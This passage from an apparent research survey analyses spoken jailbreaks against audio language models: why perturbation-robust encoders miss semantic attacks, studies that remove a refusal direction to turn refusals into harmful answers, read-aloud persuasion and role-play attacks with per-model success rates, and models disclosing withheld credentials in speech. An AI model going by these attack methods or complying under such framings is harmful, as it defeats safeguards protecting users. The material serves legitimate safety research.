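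*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports a less clear-cut result. It compares image perturbations with an attack that shows harmful content openly in the picture, which is the closest visual equivalent of clear speech. The paper tests LLaVA with FARE, a similar encoder called Sim-CLIP, and two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, that were adversarially trained on far more images.

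| Image encoder | Toxic answers to 1,200 prompts, with image perturbations | Attack success rate with visible harmful content (%) | Accuracy on questions about text in clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 503 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 299 | 55.9 | 33.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | 422 | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| ViT-H | 272 | 45.4 | 25.1 |
| ViT-G | 137 | 48.1 | 24.3 |

Replacing the original encoder with ViT-G cut the toxic answers by 73 percent but lowered the success rate of the visible attack by only 23 percent. Under a strict reading of the argument, that success rate shouldn't have fallen. But these encoders weren't perfect in the thought experiment's sense, because they also lost information from clean images. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell by almost half with ViT-G, so the model may have failed to read some of the harmful content.

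Poor reading can't be the whole explanation, since Sim-CLIP did about as badly on those questions and gave less protection. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's language model together with the larger encoders, whereas they inserted FARE and Sim-CLIP into an existing system. That training may have changed how the language model responds to harmful content, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

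### How far one sentence is from another

Decibels express the ratio of speech power to perturbation power as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a perturbation 50 decibels below the speech has 1/100,000 of the speech's power. Alexos and colleagues used even fainter perturbations in their adversarial training.

Now take two unrelated utterances, $a$ and $b$, each with average power $P$. The perturbation that would turn one into the other is their difference. With a bar for the average over time, its power is

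$$\overline{(a-b)^2} = \overline{a^2} + \overline{b^2} - 2\,\overline{ab} \approx P + P - 0 = 2P$$

The last term is close to zero because two unrelated sound waves push in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions. The difference between the utterances therefore has a power of about $2P$, which is about 200,000 times the perturbation's $P/100{,}000$. Power grows with the square of distance, so the second utterance is about 450 times as far from the first as the perturbed audio is.

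A plain fraud request and the same request inside a story are different utterances, so their waveforms differ on roughly this scale. Even if an encoder is perfectly robust out to 50 decibels, that robustness doesn't extend to a recording that far away. The encoder need not give the two requests similar vectors, and a good one shouldn't, because the words are different.

Distance between waveforms is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording makes no audible difference, yet the result differs from the original by a signal of power $4P$, twice as much as an unrelated sentence does. Replacing a half-second word in a ten-second recording changes only a twentieth of it, so the difference has an average power of about $2P/20$, or $P/10$. That replacement could reverse the meaning of the sentence, even though the difference has only a fortieth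 of the power of the one produced by the inaudible sign reversal.

### Why a larger permitted set doesn't help

A developer might try to enlarge the permitted set until it includes new wordings. But if the set contains the difference $b-a$, the condition for a perfect encoder gives

$$g(b) = g(a + (b-a)) = g(a)$$

If an encoder gives two sentences the same vectors, the language model can't distinguish them. A set defined by distance that is large enough to include the disguised versions of a fraud request also includes harmless questions about opening a bank account. The model would have to treat all of them alike, so it would either refuse the harmless questions or answer the fraudulent ones.

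Even when the permitted perturbations are small, an encoder cannot be robust for every conceivable sound and still distinguish one sentence from another. Someone could fade gradually from one sentence into another in about 630 equal steps, each at least 50 decibels below the mixture at that point. If no step may change the encoder's output, both sentences must produce the same output. The thought experiment therefore makes sense only if the guarantee applies to recordings of actual speech, with gaps between the ones that the encoder needs to distinguish.

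Some image data has wide gaps between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and resist every perturbation up to size $r$ if examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. In four standard image collections, the nearest images from different classes were at least three times as far apart as the usual perturbation limit, after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The proof concerns a small number of classes, however, and a speech encoder has to preserve much more than a class. The proof also shows only that such a classifier exists, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a developer may be unable to learn one from the available data. Assuming a perfect encoder is therefore generous to the defense.

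Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured what happens when the set of permitted changes is too large. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically certified to keep the original digit's label on 87 percent of test images under any change within a fixed limit. They then altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The certificate was correct, but it covered alterations that should have changed the label.

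Defining the permitted set by meaning is more promising, but a developer who could do it correctly would already have a detector for harmful requests. If every way of asking for help with bank fraud produced the same vectors, a refusal of the plain request would extend to all the others. This requires a distance measure that puts each disguised request closer to the plain one than to any harmless question. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new request by finding the nearest labeled example.

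Limiting perturbation size makes robustness easy to define and measure, but a real attacker doesn't have to respect the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that this limit was much harder to justify as a model of security than other possible rules, and suggested presenting defenses based on it as contributions to machine learning rather than security. This criticism is too strong for voice assistants, where hidden perturbations are a plausible threat, but it applies fully to an attacker who can say a different sentence.

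### Defenses that the argument leaves open

The argument rules out protection that comes only from making the encoder ignore perturbations, but an encoder could still help by recognizing harmful content and changing its output in response. For recordings labeled harmful, a developer could replace the original vectors in the FARE objective with vectors that lead the language model to refuse. The encoder would then act on meaning, and its success would depend on how well the labels covered new wordings of harmful requests and harmless requests that sound similar. ALMGuard (2025), which adds one fixed protective signal to incoming audio, is a possible counterexample because it tries to trigger refusals without changing the language model.

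The argument also does not cover training the whole model to refuse, since this changes the probabilities that the language model assigns to its answers. The method of Alexos and colleagues is an example because it rewards refusals of harmful requests. An encoder-only defense might also lower the attack success rate by making speech harder for the model to understand, as may have happened with text in the images, but that would not make the model safer.

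An attacker might also combine a semantic jailbreak with a perturbation. A perfectly robust encoder would remove the perturbation's effect, which could be valuable, but the attack would still succeed as often as the same words in clean speech.

### Does refusal depend on the language model?

The argument holds wherever refusal arises after the encoder, because every later component receives the same vectors. The location matters more for choosing an alternative defense. If the encoder or projector carried a distinct refusal signal, developers might be able to strengthen it there, but if refusal depends mainly on the language model, work on those components is less likely to be enough.

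Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this by removing directions from a model's internal vectors and measuring the effect on refusal. They built 588 pairs of spoken prompts in 14 categories of harm. Each pair contained a harmful request and a harmless one on a related subject, such as a request to write malware and a question about how security teams contain it. A text-to-speech program read all the prompts in one voice.

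They found each direction much as Roh and colleagues did, but from harmful and harmless prompts instead of refused and answered ones. With $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ as the two average vectors at the last position before the answer, the direction at layer $\ell$ is their difference scaled to length 1:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mu_H^{(\ell)} - \mu_B^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mu_H^{(\ell)} - \mu_B^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

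To remove the direction $r$ from a vector $h$, they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along $r$, leaving $h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, and rescaled the result to the length of $h$. They did this one layer at a time. The projector has no matching last position, so there they averaged over the vectors for the whole recording.

Their measure of refusal uses only the first token of the answer. Refusals usually start with one of a few openings, such as an apology, and compliant answers with others. If $R$ and $C$ are the two sets of opening tokens and $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, the refusal margin is

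$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

The margin is the log odds that the model opens its response by refusing rather than complying. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of refusal. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average to -0.25, or slightly worse than even odds.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers. Foo and Lee derived each direction from ten categories and tested it on 238 pairs from the other four, including fraud.

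| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | -0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | -0.14 |
| Layer 8 | -0.10 |
| Layer 14 | -2.51 |
| Layer 16 | -7.10 |
| Layer 17 | -9.19 |
| Layer 20 | -5.43 |

Removing random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02. Adding the direction to the vectors for harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24. When the researchers removed the direction at layer 16 and then restored only its original strength, a single number for each prompt, they recovered 95 percent of the lost margin.

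They also derived a direction from written prompts, using the language model without its speech front end. Removing this direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech-derived one. On written prompts, removing the speech-derived direction had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-derived one. The model therefore seems to rely on much the same internal feature for speech and text. All the recordings were word-for-word readings, so the feature may depend on something like an internal transcript. Shared wording doesn't fully explain the result, since the effect was still 0.75 times its original size on 47 reworded requests.

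The pattern recurred in the other models. Foo and Lee tested three of them on categories that they hadn't used to find the direction:

| Model | Harmful requests refused at the start (%) | Change in margin, language model | Change in margin, audio interface | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | -7.10 | -0.013 | 75 |
| Voxtral | 60 | -5.56 | -0.004 | 49 |
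| Ultravox | 83 | -7.69 | +0.40 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87 | -6.03 | -0.07 | 0 |

In the fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, the margin changed by -4.22 in the language model, and 24 percent of refusals became harmful answers. The margin result isn't comparable with the others because the researchers derived and tested the direction on the same 41 refused prompts.

### How far the evidence goes

The headline figure of -7.10 probably overstates the role of harmful content. The harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction may partly capture phrasing. When Foo and Lee used naturally written harmless prompts instead, the effect at layer 16 shrank to -1.79. This was still far larger than the -0.03 at layer 8, but smaller in magnitude than the 3.55 cutoff they had used to identify important layers.

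Another of their checks makes the smaller figure, 1.79, harder to interpret. They derived directions from pairs of sets that contained only harmless requests. Removing such a direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average but by 1.89 in the largest of eight cases. An effect of 1.79 is therefore large for a direction unrelated to harm, but within the range they observed. Foo and Lee call the original direction refusal-linked and don't claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

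Removing the direction changed the margin by a similar amount in the four models in the table, but the share of refusals it turned into harmful answers ranged from 0 to 75 percent. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, which may explain part of the difference. The first token also predicts only imperfectly whether the full answer will be a refusal. On Qwen2.5-Omni, whether the first token favored refusal or compliance matched a judgment of the full answer for 81 percent of 180 outputs, but for only 70 percent of the harmful-request outputs produced after the removal.

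The near-zero results at the projector apply only to the directions the researchers tested. When they replaced the encoder's entire output with zeros, the margin fell by 4.7 on a sample of 16 recordings, so the model was using the audio. Refusal-related information could be spread across many directions, tied to particular moments in the recording, or encoded in a way that no single direction captures. A test inside the encoder was uninformative because the encoder's final processing steps normally preserve only 2 to 3 percent of the component the researchers removed.

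The experiments also don't show where the model computes a refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were already almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, where removing the direction had little effect. Removing directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the refusal margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one early layer changes, although layer 15 has a large effect by itself and could account for much of the combined result. Foo and Lee therefore claim only that the refusal margin depends on the middle and later layers of the language model.

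That narrower claim agrees with Roh and colleagues' earlier finding that models can lose most of their refusals while their audio encoders stay frozen. Together, the two results suggest that the language model is a more promising place to defend refusal than the front end, though they don't show that the front end is irrelevant. All the speech was synthetic and the harmful requests were direct, so neither result tests what happens inside a model during a semantic spoken jailbreak.

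Like Aloufi and colleagues, Yang, Qu and colleagues found that models refuse harmful questions less reliably in speech than in text. They compared two audio models with the text model both were built on, using the same harmful questions and nearly the same written instruction. The text model gave harmful answers in 7.1 percent of attempts. Qwen2-Audio did so in 10.9 percent when the questions were written and 28.1 percent when they were spoken. For its predecessor, Qwen-Audio, the figures were 19.5 and 56.7 percent. Adding speech to these models therefore weakened their refusals of written questions, and asking the questions aloud weakened them further. An encoder that better matched speech to text might restore some of those refusals, but making the encoder ignore perturbations would not.

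### The trace that a perturbation leaves

The audit by Chen, Kim and colleagues shows what a robust encoder would have to remove in a perturbation attack, the kind of attack it was built to resist. They studied one such attack on Qwen2-Audio and kept the clean recording and the perturbation as separate signals, so they could delete parts of the perturbation, grouped by frequency, without changing the speech.

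Deleting any one of eight equal-energy parts of the perturbation left an attack success rate of only 7 to 16 percent. Turning the whole perturbation down slightly left it at 75 to 79 percent, according to the same judge. In an ordinary division into frequency bands, some bands seemed to matter far more than others, in a ranking that mostly followed how much energy each band contained. A finer division left one result unresolved, so the audit doesn't establish that any particular frequency is essential.

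The researchers also measured how far each deletion moved the model's internal vectors for the audio. After they adjusted for the energy deleted and for differences between requests, larger movements were associated with a greater chance that the attack failed. The coefficient was 0.63 at the projector and rose to 0.93 at layer 30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.51 for the increase. This is compatible with the near-zero projector results of Foo and Lee, who removed a direction related to harmful content and didn't study perturbations. A perturbation has to pass through the projector to affect the answer, and a perfectly robust encoder would block it before that point.

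The association doesn't identify the layer where the attack takes effect. Without the adjustments, the rise across the later layers was compatible with chance ($p = 0.183$), and a small experiment on 12 requests, which replaced internal vectors one layer at a time, did not locate a cause. Chen, Kim and colleagues also state that their method doesn't directly apply to semantic attacks, because it needs a clean recording and a separate signal added to it. A fraud request told as a story has no separate signal that could be removed while leaving the story intact.

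## Text jailbreaks read aloud

The simplest way to make a semantic spoken jailbreak is to take one that works in writing and have a synthetic voice read it aloud. Researchers have studied written jailbreaks for longer than spoken ones and have found many more. According to Feng and colleagues, benchmarks that use these read-aloud attacks test whether safety training on text also covers harmful meaning in speech. *JALMBench* (2025), for example, includes four attacks carried over from text and four made for audio.

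In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues argue that whether a written jailbreak still works when read aloud depends on how similarly the model represents the text and the speech internally. They published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May, changing several of the spoken results. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

### How much force the attacks keep

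Chen and colleagues tested five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, the newer Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. They used three kinds of written jailbreak. Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply. Strategy search uses a program to look for framings that work. Format-heavy jailbreaks depend on how the request is laid out on the page. For comparison, they also tested plain harmful requests and signal editing, which alters the sound of a plain spoken request, such as its speed or background noise.

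The main measure is the StrongReject score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an answer gives more specific and convincing harmful help. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were moderately harmful, so it isn't an attack success rate. The table shows averages over the five models for two sets of 100 requests, JailbreakBench and a sample from AdvBench.

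| Attack | JailbreakBench, written | JailbreakBench, spoken | AdvBench, written | AdvBench, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Persuasion | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Strategy search | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Format-heavy | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Signal editing | – | 0.23 | – | 0.11 |

The models almost never gave harmful help when asked plainly, in writing or in speech. Persuasive wording raised the score for spoken requests to 0.72, close to the score for persuasive written requests, and the recordings contained no hidden signal.

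Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't see the model's weights, which rules out the finely tuned perturbations that succeeded so often in the earlier experiments. The gap between persuasion and signal editing therefore doesn't show that meaning is more effective than engineered sound. Persuasion matters here because it doesn't require access to the weights. The attacker could also try each request several times, and the number of attempts differed between methods, so the scores reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve and only roughly rank the methods.

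The choice of voice made little difference. On three of the models, Chen and colleagues varied the synthetic voice, the speaking speed and the text-to-speech program, and spoken persuasion scored between 0.79 and 0.89 every time. A defense that converted all incoming speech to one standard voice would probably not help much against this attack.

### A bound on the difference between speech and text

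The theorem in *The Alignment Curse* compares what happens inside a model when it receives the same set of requests in writing and in speech. Let $z$ be the model's internal representation of a request, taken from its middle or later layers. Written requests produce one probability distribution over $z$, called $P_{\text{text}}$, and the spoken versions produce another, $P_{\text{speech}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are:

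$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{speech}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{speech}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{speech}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right]$$

For each representation that speech produces, the fraction compares how likely it is under speech with how likely it is under text. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the divergence is at most $d$, then

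$$\left| \Pr_{\text{speech}}(\text{unsafe}) - \Pr_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe}) \right| \le \sqrt{d/2}$$

Let $f(z)$ be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer when its internal representation is $z$. The model uses the same later layers for speech and text, so $f$ is the same function for both. The overall probability of an unsafe answer is the average of $f$ over $P_{\text{speech}}$ for speech and over $P_{\text{text}}$ for text. Because $f$ always lies between 0 and 1, these averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of representations. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$.

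For a jailbreak that succeeds in writing with probability at least $\tau$, the bound gives a minimum for speech:

$$\Pr_{\text{speech}}(\text{unsafe}) \ge \tau - \sqrt{d/2}$$

If a persuasive request for help with bank fraud works 80 percent of the time in writing and $d$ is 0.02, it must work at least 70 percent of the time in speech. The bound becomes empty once $d$ reaches 2, because $\sqrt{2/2}$ is 1 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The attack may still work in speech when the divergence is that large, but the theorem no longer limits how far the two success rates can differ. Chen and colleagues therefore call close alignment a sufficient condition for transfer and don't claim that it is the only cause.

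Billa's comparison of speech models with cascades gives a separate reason to expect text weaknesses to carry over to speech. When Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified a news item, the transcription was correct in 81 percent of cases, so most of these shared mistakes arose in the language model. The task was harmless, but a language model's vulnerability to persuasive text could carry over in the same way.

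### The bound on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B

To estimate $d$, Chen and colleagues train a classifier to tell whether an internal vector came from speech or from text. They first compress each vector to 15 numbers, because the estimate becomes unreliable with too many dimensions. For a vector $z_i$ from speech, let $s(z_i)$ be the classifier's probability that it came from speech. The estimate averages the log odds over $N$ spoken examples that the classifier did not see in training:

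$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{s(z_i)}{1 - s(z_i)}$$

An estimate of 0.02 corresponds to typical odds of about 1.02 to 1, so the classifier can barely distinguish speech from text. At 3.33, the odds are about 28 to 1.

The table applies the bound to the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model, using JailbreakBench requests. The divergences are the February estimates for the model's final layer.

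| Attack | Estimated $d$ | Largest difference allowed | Written score | Spoken score, February | Spoken score, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Strategy search | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Format-heavy | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

For persuasion, the February scores differ by 0.09 and the May scores are equal, so both results are within the limit of 0.10. For strategy search, the differences of 0.25 and 0.09 are both within the limit of 0.33. The format-heavy attack lost 0.26, but its limit is so loose that no loss could exceed it.

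These numbers illustrate the theorem but do not verify it, because the theorem concerns the probability of an unsafe answer and the scores are graded. The same proof would work for the average of any score between 0 and 1 that depended only on the answer, but StrongReject scores also depend on the request.

The divergences are also estimates, and they are probably too low. Compressing the vectors can hide differences between speech and text but can't create any, so the true divergence may be larger and the true bound looser. Small errors matter because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence. Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as stable, and in one check most settings gave 0.02 or 0.03. However, keeping 17 numbers per vector instead of 15 raised the estimate from 0.03 to 0.07, which would raise the bound from 0.12 to 0.19.

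The scores are uncertain too. Between February and May, the spoken score rose by 0.09 for persuasion and 0.16 for strategy search, while the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase stayed at 93 percent for both. This suggests the scoring changed more than the answers did. These shifts are as large as the differences the bound is supposed to explain, so it means little that the persuasion result was close to its limit in February and matched it exactly in May.

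### Where the transfer breaks down

The format-heavy attack was less effective in speech because reading text aloud discards its layout and can distort its meaning. Its average score fell from 0.71 in writing to 0.45 in speech. Most of that loss came from the Qwen2.5-Omni models and InteractiveOmni. The score fell only from 0.88 to 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and from 0.80 to 0.69 on GPT-4o-audio. Chen and colleagues describe these two as the most recent and capable models in the study, so the loss may shrink as models get better at working out what a spoken passage means.

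Unlike on the other models, the jailbreaks scored much lower in speech than in writing on InteractiveOmni. Persuasion fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and strategy search from 0.94 to 0.33. The February estimate of the divergence for persuasion was 3.40, well past the point where the bound stops being informative. Plots of the internal vectors also showed speech and text separating, which did not happen for persuasion on Qwen2.5-Omni.

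InteractiveOmni still went along with nearly every request when persuasion moved from writing to speech, though its help was less harmful. The share of answers without a refusal phrase fell only from 100 to 96 percent, so this result should not be read as a safety success. The model may have followed the long spoken requests less well, in which case its answers to harmless requests could also be worse. Its handling of audio was not generally robust either, since two attacks that combine speech with written text scored 0.63 and 0.69.

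Poor alignment between speech and text weakened the attack on this model but did not stop it. Persuasion still raised the spoken score well above the 0.09 for plain requests. On the AdvBench sample, the spoken score was even higher, at 0.53, compared with 0.84 in writing.

The contrast between InteractiveOmni and Qwen2.5-Omni fits the theory, but the models also differ in design and training, so we can't conclude from it that alignment caused the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a trend within each of two Qwen2.5-Omni models. They added noise to spoken jailbreaks to gradually push the models' internal representations of speech away from those of text. The correlation between estimated divergence and transfer was between -0.89 and -0.98 for each combination of model, attack and text-to-speech program they plotted. When all the points for each model were pooled, it was -0.84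 for the smaller model and -0.77 for the larger. They report that the correlation was already negative before they added any noise.

Enough noise does weaken semantic jailbreaks, though perhaps only because it makes the speech harder for the model to recognize. Noise also degrades ordinary use. Billa found that background chatter as loud as the speech lowered the accuracy of end-to-end models on two harmless tasks by 3.9 to 12.7 percent.

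### Defenses can carry over too

Developers normally want speech and text to be better aligned, because this lets a voice assistant use everything its language model learned from writing. But the theorem shows that an encoder that represents speech more faithfully can also carry weaknesses over from text more reliably. Written persuasion scores 0.84 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so an encoder that made speech equivalent to text would produce the same score in speech.

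But nothing in the theorem is specific to attacks. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues apply it to defenses. If a defense keeps the probability of an unsafe answer to written requests at or below $\varepsilon$, then for the same requests in speech

$$\Pr_{\text{speech}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{d/2}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model until written persuasion succeeds only 5 percent of the time. With a divergence of 0.02, spoken persuasion could succeed at most 15 percent of the time, even if the developer never trained on speech. Close alignment makes speech about as safe or unsafe as text, so it helps when the model handles text well, a case the name "alignment curse" leaves out.

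The result can't yet serve as a safety certificate. To guarantee that speech adds at most one percentage point of risk, a developer would need a divergence of 0.0002 or less. When Chen and colleagues tested their estimator on two identical distributions, where the true divergence is zero, it returned 0.006, 30 times that limit.

According to the appendix, attackers may also design perturbations to break the alignment between speech and text. A robust encoder is therefore still useful, since it could preserve that alignment while the text defense handles the meaning.

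The results for plain harmful requests fit this account. In the February analysis, their divergence could also fall below 2, and the models refused most of them in both forms. Several defenses built from text also work on speech. Roh and colleagues found that a written system prompt, an instruction sent with every request, brought unsafe answers close to zero in speech models that fine-tuning on harmless data had made unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025) steers audio models with refusal signals taken from text, and a refusal direction that Foo and Lee derived from text worked almost as well on speech as one derived from speech. However, none of these results shows that a text defense stops spoken persuasion.

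### An independent comparison of speech and text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave eight model variants the same requests in writing and in speech, in English and Chinese, except that GPT-4o-Audio received only the spoken versions. They discarded any synthetic recording in which a speech recognition program got more than 5 percent of the words wrong, which makes mishearing a less likely explanation for the results.

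Switching from text to speech did little to reduce how often models refused openly harmful requests. The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of them, counting answers that redirected the user to safe help. Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in clear speech (92.1 percent) than in written English (82.5 percent).

Jailbreaks lowered refusal rates in both writing and speech. The most effective ones took several turns of conversation and pushed the refusal rate in writing below 15 percent for most models. Wang and colleagues found that refusal fell further in writing than in speech, which they attribute to models giving longer, more detailed unsafe answers in writing but falling back on short refusals in speech. In *The Alignment Curse*, all three written attacks were also somewhat less effective on average in speech.

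These results look better than the earlier ones for Qwen2-Audio, which refused spoken requests less reliably than written ones in two studies. Newer models may represent speech and text more similarly, as the theorem would suggest, or their developers may have added safety training on speech. The studies also used different requests and judges, so comparing them can't show how much either explanation accounts for the difference. The choice of measure also matters. When Aloufi and colleagues analyzed toxicity, they found that Phi-4-Multimodal tended to give more toxic answers to speech than to text, while the opposite was true of Qwen2-Audio.

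One text safeguard that clearly failed to carry over to speech is the protection of credentials, such as account numbers and API keys (secret codes that give software access to a service). Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save credentials that the models should have withheld. The table shows how often the models disclosed them, with English and Chinese combined.

| Model | Credentials disclosed, written (%) | Credentials disclosed, clear speech (%) |
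|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro had by far the best protection in text and lost most of it in speech. Wang and colleagues' figures show text safeguards failing to transfer to speech only for the two Gemini models, although they present the failure as general. All five open variants disclosed slightly fewer credentials in speech than in text, by 3 to 7 percentage points, but they had little protection in text to begin with.

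When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash directly whether the content of clear English recordings was sensitive, it answered correctly 98.0 percent of the time, yet it disclosed the credentials in 88.8 percent of the same recordings. The model could recognize the problem in speech but didn't act on it, so mishearing doesn't explain the failure well. Gemini-3-Pro still refused openly harmful requests in speech but no longer protected credentials, so a developer can't test one safeguard in speech and assume that the others also work.

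Luo and colleagues argue more broadly that safety training on text is insufficient for audio. They worry that a model may refuse a written request but comply with the same words when the speaker's delivery shifts the model's internal representations. *The Alignment Curse* found that voice and speed had only a small effect, but its tests began with persuasion that already worked. It therefore showed that changing the voice barely weakens a successful jailbreak, but didn't test whether doing so can turn a refusal into an answer.

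## Role-play compared with other spoken attacks

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that spoken fictional framing got GPT-4o to answer 78 percent of a small set of forbidden questions, compared with 23 percent when they asked plainly. But when Chen and colleagues tried the same method on a 2025 version of the model for *The Alignment Curse*, it scored only 0.06 out of 1 for harmfulness.

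Results like these are hard to compare across studies because the requests, models and judges differ. Feng and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on the same ten open models, using the same 100 harmful requests, text-to-speech program and judge. They also used 100 harmless requests to measure needless refusals. The models received only audio, except for written instructions that one defense added. The study did not test closed commercial systems or adversarially trained models.

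Three of the attacks change the wording. A literal jailbreak uses spoken versions of the explicit override language common in written jailbreaks. Role-play puts the request inside a fictional scene that gives the model a part. Dilution places the request among unrelated harmless tasks. The other two attacks keep the meaning of the request and vary the recording. One changes the delivery, including the language, and the other applies ordinary audio processing, such as changing the speed or adding noise.

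| Attack | Recordings tried per request | Average length (seconds) | Attack success rate, no defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Literal jailbreak | 1 | 23.1 | 17.6 |
| Role-play | 1 | 24.8 | 37.6 |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 1 | 25.9 | 16.5 |
| Changes of delivery | 20 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Signal changes | 20 | 6.8 | 22.3 |

Role-play succeeded about five times as often as plain speech and more than twice as often as the other two rewordings. The literal and diluted recordings were about as long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The judge counted a response as a success only if it gave concrete harmful help, so staying in character was not enough. However, Feng and colleagues don't report how well the judge's labels matched human labels on role-play specifically, and fictional answers may be harder to classify than most.

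### One attempt and twenty attempts

Changes of delivery have the highest success rate in the table, but that rate counts a request as a success if any of 20 recordings worked, while role-play had one recording per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Both numbers may be correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better.

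Some limits on the comparison follow from arithmetic. Let $R$ be the share of requests for which at least one of the 20 recordings worked, and $r$ the average success rate of a single recording. Then

$$\frac{R}{20} \le r \le R$$

The lower limit applies if exactly one recording worked for each successful request, and the upper limit if all 20 did. For changes of delivery, $r$ could be from 2.3 to 45.8 percent, so a single attempt might be less or more effective than role-play, at 37.6 percent. For signal changes, $r$ can't exceed 22.3 percent, so role-play was more effective per attempt. That ranking doesn't extend to perturbations tuned against a particular model. Feng and colleagues didn't test such perturbations, which succeeded far more often in the experiments on Qwen2-Audio.

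The first of the 20 recordings was always unaltered, so about 7 percentage points of each best-of-20 rate come from requests that already worked in plain speech.

The delivery result is also weaker evidence about tone of voice than its name suggests. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and the other 86 percent were translations into nine languages. Most were intelligible. In a speech recognition check on a sample, the average error rate was below 6 percent for every language except Italian, and the researchers regenerated recordings that were too garbled. But accent, emotion, age and speaking rate varied along with the language, so the 45.8 percent can't be divided among them. Feng and colleagues counted which features appeared in the successful recordings, but they warn that these counts don't measure any feature's effect.

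Twenty attempts take an attacker longer than one. Preparing the recordings, getting the answers and judging them took about 75 seconds per request for changes of delivery and 12 seconds for role-play. Feng and colleagues therefore treat changes of delivery as a measure of worst-case vulnerability and role-play as the more practical threat among the changes of wording.

### Results by model

The averages combine models that behave very differently.

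| Model | Plain speech (%) | Role-play (%) | Best of 20, delivery (%) | Best of 20, signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 5 | 55 | 62 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 37 | 44 | 3 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 52 | 60 | 37 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7 | 35 | 59 | 34 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 20 | 53 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 45 | 24 | 1 |
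| Voxtral-Mini | 6 | 75 | 53 | 24 |
| Voxtral-Small | 19 | 86 | 66 | 40 |

The difference between changing a request's meaning and changing its audio signal is clearest in the results for Qwen3-Omni. The model gave no unsafe answers to plain requests, and trying 20 signal changes on each request succeeded for only one of 100. Role-play succeeded on 45 of the 100 requests at the first attempt, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 55 percent. A defense that made the model ignore the signal changes completely would have prevented only that one success and would not have affected the role-play attacks.

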